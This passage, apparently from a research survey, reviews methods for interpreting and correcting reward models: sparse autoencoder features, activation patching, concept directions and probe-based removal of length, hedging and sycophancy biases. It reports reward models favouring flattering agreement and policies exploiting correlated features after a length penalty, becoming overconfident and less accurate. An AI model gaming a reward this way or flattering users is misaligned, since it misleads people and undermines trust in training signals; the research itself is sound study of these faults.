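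His better argument was that features show what else an edit has changed. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias might also delete its final full stop, and the reward model might be responding to that deletion. This is a weakness of counterfactual pairs, and it may be why the rewriters in the search by Wang and colleagues often got different score changes from the same edit. Listing the features that differ between two versions could help explain such disagreements, if the autoencoder has a feature for whatever changed.

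### Safety features and the comparisons that teach them

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the comparisons that teach a reward model to judge safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then applied an autoencoder with 16,384 features, at most 64 of them active at once, to a layer three-quarters of the way through the network. They trained the autoencoder first on web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data, where they expected the network to represent the meaning of the whole sentence.

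They ranked the features by a contrast score:

sᵢ = (activity in chosen answers − activity in rejected answers) ÷ (activity in both + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

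They used these 32 features to calculate how strongly each comparison favoured the safer answer. To test whether the calculation had found the right comparisons, they reversed the labels of the highest-ranked 5% and trained new reward models. If reward models learn safety from those comparisons, the new models should be worse at judging safety but still good at everything else.

| How the researchers chose the 5% to reverse | Safety accuracy, 1B | Chat accuracy, 1B | Safety accuracy, 3B | Chat accuracy, 3B |
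|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Largest gap in the original reward model's scores | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| The 32 safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing the labels on comparisons selected using the features lowered safety accuracy the most and left chat accuracy intact. The effect was already large with 0.5% of the labels reversed (about 500), which lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%.

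This experiment is also relevant to the objection that reading the text might work just as well. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the comparisons directly and reversed the 5% it ranked highest. Safety accuracy for the smaller model stayed at 91.9%, and chat accuracy fell to 76.8%. The features were clearly better at this task, though GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards.

Cleaning the data had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of comparisons that the researchers' calculation ranked lowest raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. But with an autoencoder trained only on web text, the same procedure lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 90.3%.

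These results show that the features identify influential training data, but not how much a finished reward model relies on each feature. Shi and colleagues tested this directly for one feature, which was active on refusals and on text discouraging violence. Multiplying its strength by five raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary ones. The feature therefore affects the score, mainly in safety comparisons, but the test covered only one of the 32 features.

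A feature's name can be misleading. Shi and colleagues list one feature under unsafe behaviour and name it "harmful or unsafe content", but in GPT-4o's explanation, it is active on text about avoiding harm and promoting respect. In one example, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen answer gives tips, and the rejected one refuses because the activity is not "safe or positive". The feature may respond to needless moralising, which raters would have good reason to reject, but an auditor who read only the name would conclude that the reward model penalises harm.

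### Reward models built from features

A developer can also make the score depend on such features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a design called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, discarded all the layers above it, and calculated the score directly from the features:

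r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

They then fitted the weights to ordinary preference comparisons. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. Each score is therefore a sum of at most 192 terms, and anyone can look up the weight of each one.

| GPT-4o's description of the feature | Points per 1,000 units of activity |
|---|---|
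| Calculations and programming | +0.80 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.71 |
| Derogatory and offensive text | −0.83 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.88 |

These weights look reasonable, but the descriptions are again only as accurate as the reader's interpretation of the features. One of the three printed examples for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Rewarding this feature would then partly mean rewarding a stock closing line, much like "Hope this helps!", which Wang and colleagues found raises the scores another reward model gives to programming answers.

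The design did not make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model of the time, although newer reward models score above 84. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random weights before preference training lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

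The formula accounts for the whole score, which no autoencoder added to an existing reward model can do, but it covers only the final step of the computation. Preference training also adjusted the layers below the autoencoder, which determine when each feature is active. If the network learned to activate the "ethical considerations" feature whenever an answer sounded confident, the feature's weight would still look reasonable. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by describing the features after preference training, though GPT-4o bases each description on a limited set of examples.

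High accuracy in a predictor built from features is also poor evidence that those particular features matter. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an unchanged chatbot version of the language model Gemma 2 and selected 256 features that were more often active in either the preferred or the rejected answers. It measured how far the model's state pointed in each feature's direction and trained a small network to predict preferences from the results. The network was 94.4% accurate on a set of safety comparisons, but a version that used random directions instead reached 93.0%. On two other datasets, the selected directions were ahead by only 2 to 3 points. The information needed to predict these choices was spread widely through the model's state.

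### Stronger reward models

Two studies from 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to reward models much stronger than the one built on GPT-J. Both started with a fault chosen in advance, so neither tested the open-ended search that Riggs and Brinkmann had in mind.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for features that are active when a harmless change reverses a reward model's preference. The models it studied included the RewardBench 2 leader that Fein and colleagues had tested. To make one kind of change, the researchers found the words the score was most sensitive to and had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, repeating this until the preference flipped. To make another, they added a warning to the better answer and a line calling the worse answer helpful and safe. An answer with the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence could then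 score lower than one with the wrong date.

A small classifier had to distinguish the altered pairs from the original ones. On reworded harmlessness comparisons, it was right 94.6% of the time when it used the autoencoder's features from the leading model, and 50.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it used the raw state. The autoencoder calculates its features from the raw state, so the raw state must also contain the information. But the researchers averaged both over all the tokens in an answer, which can hide a brief change in the raw state, while a feature that is normally inactive still stands out. GPT-4o had written the altered answers, so the classifier may have partly recognised GPT-4o's style rather than the cause of the reversal. The features also helped locate simpler manipulations. In one of the weaker reward models, the tokens in the added phrases activated them most.

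In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how six reward models reward formatting. The models had 8 billion parameters each and were built on Llama 3.1. The researchers wrote 500 answers in two versions, one with headings, lists and bold type and one in plain text with the same words. They then looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, and set the top ten to zero.

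The effect shows up on RM-Bench, which varies the formatting of right and wrong answers. Before the ten features were removed, the six models were right 88% of the time on average when the correct answer had the better formatting, but only 46% when the wrong answer did. Afterwards, the figures were 83% and 54%. Removing the features therefore reduced the difference that formatting made by about 30%, but as in the first study, most of it remained.

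One of these features is another example of why descriptions need checking. GPT-4o-mini described it as marking sections that highlight "key features or attributes of items or concepts", but in the printed examples it is active on the double asterisks that produce bold type, whatever the text is about.

Sun and colleagues also took the formatting features they had found in one Skywork model and removed them from the other five. All five became less inclined to prefer well-formatted wrong answers, so the same features had influenced each model. But the size of the effect varied greatly. In one model, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% when the wrong answer had the better formatting and fell from 92% to 54% when the correct answer did. The features come from the shared language model, and each reward model's own training seems to determine how much they affect its scores.

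The researchers borrowed a public set of autoencoders made for the original Llama model, which fitted the reward models well only in the first ten of 32 layers. Beyond those, the errors in the rebuilt state grew by orders of magnitude, probably because preference training had changed the later layers most. Even in the first ten, replacing the state with its rebuilt version moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. This error is harmless if it shifts the scores of both answers in a pair equally, but otherwise it can be as large as the effects researchers hope to measure. Borrowed autoencoders are therefore best suited to studying surface properties such as bold type, for which Sun and colleagues found most of the features in layers 1 to 3. A judgment such as whether an answer flatters the user may form only in the later layers, and studying it would require an autoencoder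 trained on the reward model itself.

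## Whether internal measurements identify what causes the score

A sparse autoencoder splits a reward model's internal state into features. Researchers can also split the state by the part of the network that produced it, and this requires no extra training. Nadaf argues that reward models are in several respects easier to inspect this way than chatbots. A reward model has only one output to explain, while a researcher studying a chatbot must choose among many output probabilities. Preference data also already consists of pairs of answers to contrast.

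The split follows from r = w · h + b, because the final state h is a sum. In a Llama model, each token starts as a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that list twice. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks, so

r = w · (starting state) + w · (block 1) + … + w · (block 64) + b

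Each term is one block's contribution to the score. Suppose a network has a state of two numbers and three layers with one block each, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5.

| Part | What it adds to the state | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 |
| Layer 2 | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
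| Constant b | | 0.5 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3.5 |

Real reward models also rescale the whole state just before the last layer. Nadaf calculates contributions without this step, so they are on a slightly different scale from the score.

### When a large contribution has no effect

A contribution measures what a block added on one run. It does not show what the score would have been without the block, because what later blocks add depends on what earlier ones added. In the example, suppose layers 2 and 3 each add (1, −1) if the second number in the state is at least 2. Normally, layer 1 raises the second number to 2, layer 2 brings it back to 1, and layer 3 adds nothing.

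| Layer | Contribution | Change in the score if the layer is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The score depends on layer 1, even though layer 2 has the largest contribution. Without layer 1, the second number stays at 1 and neither later layer responds. The score falls to 1.5, although one would expect it to rise because layer 1's contribution is negative. Without layer 2, the second number is still 2 when it reaches layer 3, which then makes the same addition. This redundancy keeps the score at 3.5.

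### Two rankings that disagree

Nadaf measured contributions and causal effects in two open 32-layer reward models, ArmoRM and a Skywork model older than the one that leads RewardBench 2. The answers came from the first RewardBench.

A block's effect on the comparison between two answers is its contribution to the preferred answer's score minus its contribution to the rejected answer's score. The last layers have the largest effects by this measure. The final feed-forward block ranked among the top ten of the 64 blocks for at least 192 of 200 pairs, in both models and in all three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness). In the Skywork model, mostly the same blocks ranked highest in every category, so the ranking is little help in identifying which property earned the reward.

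Nadaf measured causes with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. The reward model processes the preferred answer, but one block's activity is replaced with its activity from the run on the rejected answer. The change in the score is that block's effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, which shows what breaks a behaviour, and calls the reverse denoising, which shows what restores it. Nadaf's comparison used only noising, but the two methods can give different results when two blocks are redundant, because disrupting one may do nothing while restoring either may be enough.

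These are the top three blocks for one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model:

| Rank | By contribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward, layer 32 (5.60 points) | Feed-forward, layer 1 (30.31 points) |
| 2 | Feed-forward, layer 31 (1.90) | Feed-forward, layer 2 (11.53) |
| 3 | Feed-forward, layer 30 (0.91) | Attention, layer 1 (6.09) |

On a correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest effects. Nadaf then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures across all 64 blocks. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the blocks in the same order, but the average was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that contributions are useful for exploring a reward model but cannot support a claim about causes.

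The correlations are weak evidence because Nadaf patched only one pair per category in each model. Patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair, while calculating contributions takes ten seconds. The ArmoRM figures are also less reliable because Nadaf used the plain average of the model's 19 output directions, although ArmoRM weights its outputs differently for each prompt.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that other routes make up for a missing late block but nothing downstream can replace an early one. Redundancy cannot explain the result for the final feed-forward block, because only the rescaling step and the last layer come after it. Replacing what this block adds to the final token should therefore change the score by roughly the difference in its contributions, here 5.6 points. Yet Nadaf reports almost no effect from patching the late blocks with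 the largest contributions.

The cause may be how the patch handles answers of different lengths. It copies activity position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activity. The last layer reads only that token, so patching the final block could not change the score.

The large effects in the early layers are also suspect. Activity in the first layer mostly reflects which word is at each position, and the two answers have different words at the same positions, so the patch at least partly scrambles the text. Its effect of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness category, so the patched state probably resembled neither answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different patching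 methods can lead to different conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some push a model outside its normal range. Counterfactual pairs of equal length that differ in only a few words would make a fairer comparison.

### How later layers respond to a removal

Research on ordinary language models gives better evidence that a component's direct contribution to an answer can differ from the effect of removing it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers can compensate for a removed layer. Researchers removed one layer at a time while a model processed 1,209 factual prompts, then added up the resulting changes in what later layers contributed directly to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation after the removal of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, though it was incomplete and varied a good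 deal.

It is tempting to picture these later components as backups that switch on in an emergency, like layer 3 in the example. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a different mechanism in four chatbots that judged whether statements were true. In each chatbot, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers changed the activity of these neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict:

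support = own part + γ × λ

λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when the neurons behave as they would for the opposite verdict. Of the 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to λ, whereas a switch would not respond until the signal fell below some level. For 52 of them, γ was negative, which means they were already counteracting the signal in the intact model.

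Suppose one component adds 5 points to a score and another, a counterweight, subtracts 2 in response. Removing the first component also stops the counterweight, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 5. The score would also fall by 3 if there were no counterweight but a backup component added 2 points after the removal. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases by removing the component once, but they can by measuring the score with the component set to several strengths.

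Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. If its activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, the neutral value is 2. Zero is below even the value for the false statement, so setting the neuron to zero exaggerates the signal for "false". Ablating autoencoder features partly avoids this problem because those features are normally at zero. The results come from one task with a one-word answer, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a reward model.

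### A direction for agreement

Nadaf's study also reports two results about sycophancy in the Skywork model that seem to conflict. The first is behavioural. When Nadaf gave the model a false claim with two replies, an honest correction and a flattering agreement, the model scored the flattering reply lower. The effect size was −5.82, and a magnitude above 0.8 usually counts as large.

The effect size of −5.82 comes from two pairs. It is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so drops of 1.0 and 1.3 points would give the same effect size as drops of 10 and 13. It therefore shows that the two drops were similar, but not whether they were large. With only two pairs, it is not statistically significant at the 5% level by an ordinary t-test.

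The second result comes from inside the network. Nadaf took pairs of answers that did and did not express agreement, averaged the difference between their internal states, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a concept direction. Nadaf then added multiples of it to the model's state, and each unit raised the score by about one point. Five other concepts also raised the score:

| Concept | Cosine similarity to the reward direction | Points per unit added | Points ÷ cosine |
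|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

This seemingly causal test adds almost no information beyond the cosines. By default, Nadaf's method adds the direction at the final layer, where little computation remains except multiplying by w, so the change in the score must be roughly the cosine times the length of w. The ratio in the last column confirms this, since it is about 2.9 for every concept. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be more informative because later layers could then process it.

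The directions also seem to capture more than the concepts they are named after. The directions for confidence and hedging both raise the score, although the two concepts are close to opposites. In the behavioural tests, the same model scored confident and longer answers lower, though on only two or three pairs each. Perhaps the examples of each concept were also better or more developed than the answers Nadaf compared them with. All six directions would then point partly towards general quality.

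To reconcile the two results on sycophancy, Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement, where the user is right, and penalises flattering agreement. Research on chatbots makes this plausible. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) calculated separate directions for agreeing with a correct claim, agreeing with a false one and praising the user. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Adding the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points, and changed the other two behaviours by at most about one point.

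However, Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study reward models. They also found that the two agreement directions became more similar again from about layer 30. Nadaf took the Skywork direction from the final layer, so it may mix both kinds of agreement.

Both results could also occur if the model does reward agreement itself. Hypothetically, a correct answer might earn 2 points and agreement with the user another 0.5.

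| | Reply that agrees | Reply that disagrees | Gap in favour of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| The user is wrong | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

This reward model would pass Nadaf's behavioural test, because flattering agreement with a false claim scores 1.5 points lower than the correct reply. But if the model could not distinguish the correct reply from the incorrect one, the 0.5-point bonus for agreement would decide the ranking. Testing all four combinations of agreement and correctness would reveal the bonus, because the average score gap between agreeing and disagreeing would be 0.5. For a reward model that rewarded only correctness, the average gap would be zero.

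The behavioural test deserves more weight than the agreement direction because it directly measures what matters here, whether a flattering falsehood outscores an honest correction. But two pairs are too few to show that the model strongly penalises sycophancy. Fein and colleagues ran much larger tests, in which newer Skywork models often favoured answers that agreed with a user who was wrong. Those tests are better evidence about the Skywork family, but not about this older model.

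### Outputs named after qualities

Concept directions get their names after training. ArmoRM has named parts from the start. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took an existing reward model, left its layers unchanged and fitted 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets. A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each output a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

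score = g₁r₁′ + g₂r₂′ + … + g₁₉r₁₉′

Each g is a weight and each r′ is an adjusted output, so anyone can see how much the honesty output contributed to a score. But an output's name only identifies the ratings it learned to predict. The honesty ratings came from GPT-4, and those for one of the two helpfulness outputs came from about 200 people in the United States.

Most of the outputs also turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity, whatever their names. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each one:

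r′ = r − λ × r_verbosity

Here λ is a constant chosen separately for each output so that the adjusted output had no correlation with verbosity across one dataset. The adjusted output may still correlate with verbosity on other prompts.

A 2026 forum study tested whether each output, before weighting, gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. An output passed if it did so in at least 65% of pairs, with a positive and statistically significant difference. The study reports that 17 outputs passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated for five separate qualities. Only one passed on 800 of Anthropic's comparisons. For the five outputs that match HelpSteer2's qualities, the study also built pairs that differ mainly in the quality concerned:

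| Output | Anthropic's comparisons | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity output shows most clearly why the choice of pairs matters. It identifies the wordier answer almost perfectly when little else differs, but it picks the preferred answer less than half the time in Anthropic's data, probably because those raters were not choosing the wordier answer.

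In Anthropic's comparisons about harm, the preferred answer is often a refusal, so an accurate measure of helpfulness should often score the rejected answer higher. The low figure for helpfulness therefore does not show that the output is faulty either.

The contrast between 1 and 18 passes is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so 65% is a demanding standard for that data. Several outputs that failed it still did clearly better than chance, including truthfulness at 59.9%. On HelpSteer2, four of the five overall figures in the table are below 65%, so the 18 passes must have been counted under a looser rule. HelpSteer2 is also a favourable test for ArmoRM, which learned these five outputs from an earlier dataset with the same five qualities.

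Some of the study's labels are doubtful too. It reports results for outputs called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which are in the list ArmoRM's developers published. The one output that passed on Anthropic's data was "readability", which in the published list refers to the readability of code. The results for the five HelpSteer qualities are safer to use because their names match the published list.

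Even a correctly labelled output may also track other qualities. The study found a correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness outputs across 1,600 answers, so if the helpfulness output predicts people's choices, that may be because it tracks correctness.

The label "honesty" on one of a reward model's outputs identifies the ratings that output was trained to predict. A correlation with people's judgments shows whether the output tracks honesty on a particular set of answers. Neither shows whether honesty affects the final score, since the gate may give that output almost no weight. A developer could test this by scoring two answers that differ only in honesty, then setting the honesty output to the same value for both and scoring them again. If the original gap in the score disappears, honesty affects the score through the honesty output. If the gap remains, honesty affects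 the score through other outputs, which an auditor reading only the labels would not have checked.

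## What happens when a fault is found and corrected

Finding a fault in a reward model is worth the effort only if developers can correct it. They can fix the training data and retrain the model, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed 1,000 labels that favoured unsafe answers. They can also edit the finished reward model, subtract a penalty from its score, or replace it with written criteria.

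Most tests of such repairs only rescore existing answers and check whether the ranking has improved. A few also train a policy on the repaired reward, which is the only way to find out what a chatbot would learn from it.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

After measuring biases in five reward models, Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by deleting one direction from the model's final internal state. The method has four steps:

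1. Collect answers with and without the unwanted property. For length, these are long and short versions of the same correct solution. For hedging, they are the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. Run the reward model on each answer and record its state h at the last token, just before the last layer.
3. Calculate a difference-of-means direction, as Nadaf did for concepts such as agreement. This direction is the probe, p:

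p = (average h with the property − average h without it) ÷ length of that difference

4. For every new answer, subtract the part of the state that lies along p before calculating the score:

h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α = 1, this projection removes the whole component. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first adjust the probes to be at right angles to one another.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, and its average is (4, 5) for long answers and (1, 1) for short ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). If a new answer has the state h = (2, 1), then p · h = 2, so the projection subtracts 2p = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). With the weights w = (2, −1) and a constant of 0.5, the score falls from 3.5 to 2.7.

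When the last layer is a plain weighted sum, this has the same effect as changing the weights once:

w_new = w − α × (w · p) × p

The repair therefore takes little compute and needs no retraining. But it is crude, because it changes the score by the same amount per unit of the property, whatever the context.

### Biases that shrank

The table shows how much each reward model's accuracy changed when the correct answer was longer or hedged, before and after the repair. Ideally, accuracy would not change in either column.

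| Reward model | Longer correct answer, before → after | Hedged correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | +34.2 → +0.8 points | −9.4 → +3.6 points |
| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 |
| Allen Institute 8B (Llama) | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama), the leader | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 |

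The same method corrected the OpenAssistant model's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones. The leading model's small improvement on length was not statistically significant.

The hedging repair worked well on questions that the leader had ranked wrongly. After the repair, the leader preferred the plain version of the correct answer only 23% to 51% of the time on these questions, so it had become more favourable to hedging where it was unreliable. The repair went somewhat too far on questions that the leader had ranked correctly, where the leader preferred the hedged version 26% to 41% of the time although the hedge added nothing.

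Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In the test that added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, full removal raised the correlation between the preferred label and the larger Qwen-based model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leading model, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing half the component (α = 0.5) left it unchanged. A developer would have to tune the strength of removal for each reward model.

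The correction had a less even effect on position bias. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of the OpenAssistant model's accuracy across positions A to D fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the leading model's stayed at about 7.6.

### The cost in accuracy and scale

These repairs reduced accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any repair and never fell below 69.3% afterward, even when Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and hedging directions together. Their statistical test ruled out an average loss as large as five points, but that is a wide margin, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

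Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which matters in RLHF. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dividing all scores by four has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by four. A developer who kept the old β would therefore get much weaker training and might credit the repair with improvements that came from training less.

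The hedging probe did carry over to other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, it changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty on average, compared with 2.4 for the answers they replaced.

### Selecting answers with the repaired score

Fein and colleagues also tested the length repair in best-of-N sampling. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 807 school mathematics problems, and each reward model picked one answer per problem. With the repair, the average share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

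An automatic judge that adjusts for length compared the answers each reward model picked for general requests before and after the repair. It slightly preferred the answers picked after the repair for four reward models (51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons), but not for the Allen Institute's model (46.2%). The tests did not involve training a policy, so they show only that the repair helps most of these reward models pick slightly better answers from a fixed set.

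Even this modest test can expose a repair that only appears to work. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that, on general requests, this method cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On the mathematics problems, the share of correct picks fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

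### Why sycophancy resisted

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built the probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. These are the leader's results before and after its removal:

| Questions | Followed a wrong suggestion after ranking the answers correctly | Followed a right suggestion after ranking the answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% |
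| MMLU | 23.9% → 22.3% | 43.4% → 38.3% |
| PlausibleQA | 11.7% → 11.0% | 27.3% → 22.7% |
| BigBench | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Some loss in the right-hand column is unavoidable, since a reward model that ignored the user's opinion could never use it to correct its own mistake. But the repair removed too much helpful agreement. On school mathematics, the leader lost 21 points of helpful agreement to remove 4 points of harmful agreement.

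The Allen Institute's model did even worse. After the repair, it followed wrong suggestions on the same questions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and followed right ones 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

A further test suggests why, using simple linear classifiers trained on the reward models' final states. The classifiers could tell long answers from short ones almost perfectly in four of the five models. But in distinguishing agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, they ranked a random pair of examples correctly only 49% to 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If the final state barely distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, a correction along a single direction cannot remove one and keep the other.

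As early as 2024, Papadatos and Freedman tried to correct sycophancy by using a linear probe to subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. If the probe responds to all agreement, such a penalty also lowers the score of responses that agree with a user who is right.

### Training a policy with a length penalty

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this by training policies, which the probe experiments did not do. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against the leading Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

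reward = score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

The training algorithm sampled four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers tested three values of λ and did four runs of 600 steps for each value.

| Measure after training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
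| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Dropped a correct answer when the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 it also made the chatbot more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Chatbots trained without the penalty were as accurate and as confident as the original model, so the penalty caused both side effects. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

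The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that training stops exploiting one unwanted feature and exploits a correlated one instead. They argue that the penalty in this case discouraged hedges because they add length, and that the reward model already gave hedged answers lower scores.

At λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. The experiment did not test whether the reward for confidence caused either change, or whether the chatbot had begun to refuse more questions. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

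The penalty also did not correct a measured bias. This reward model has little preference for longer answers to the same prompt, and it gave lower scores to correct solutions when Fein and colleagues made them longer. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer adds 2.7 points to its score, so the penalty may have caused harm by overcorrecting. The experiment is good evidence that a correction can damage something nobody was monitoring, but weaker evidence that removing a real bias of ordinary size would do so.

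### When one correction feeds another bias

A simple case from the paper's proof shows when substitution should happen. Suppose that the score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality, and that a correction removes the part for length. If these properties are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, the best policy changes as follows:

change in average confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) ÷ β

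change in average quality = −(covariance of length and quality) ÷ β

Correcting a reward for length makes the model's answers more confident if the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, because the reward had favored longer, less confident ones. The correction lowers quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better. Both effects are larger when β is small.

These covariances belong to the starting model, so no measurement on a benchmark's fixed set of answers can reveal them. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing four starting models for which one reward model and one correction give identical benchmark results but four different outcomes:

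| | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring quality and the other features in the policies trained before and after the correction. A benchmark could not distinguish them, even if it included the true quality of every answer.

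Substitution can happen only when unwanted features are correlated with one another and carry some information about quality. The researchers found such a correlation in 14,375 replies from eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery in conversations like these, although it did not measurably do so in the training experiment.

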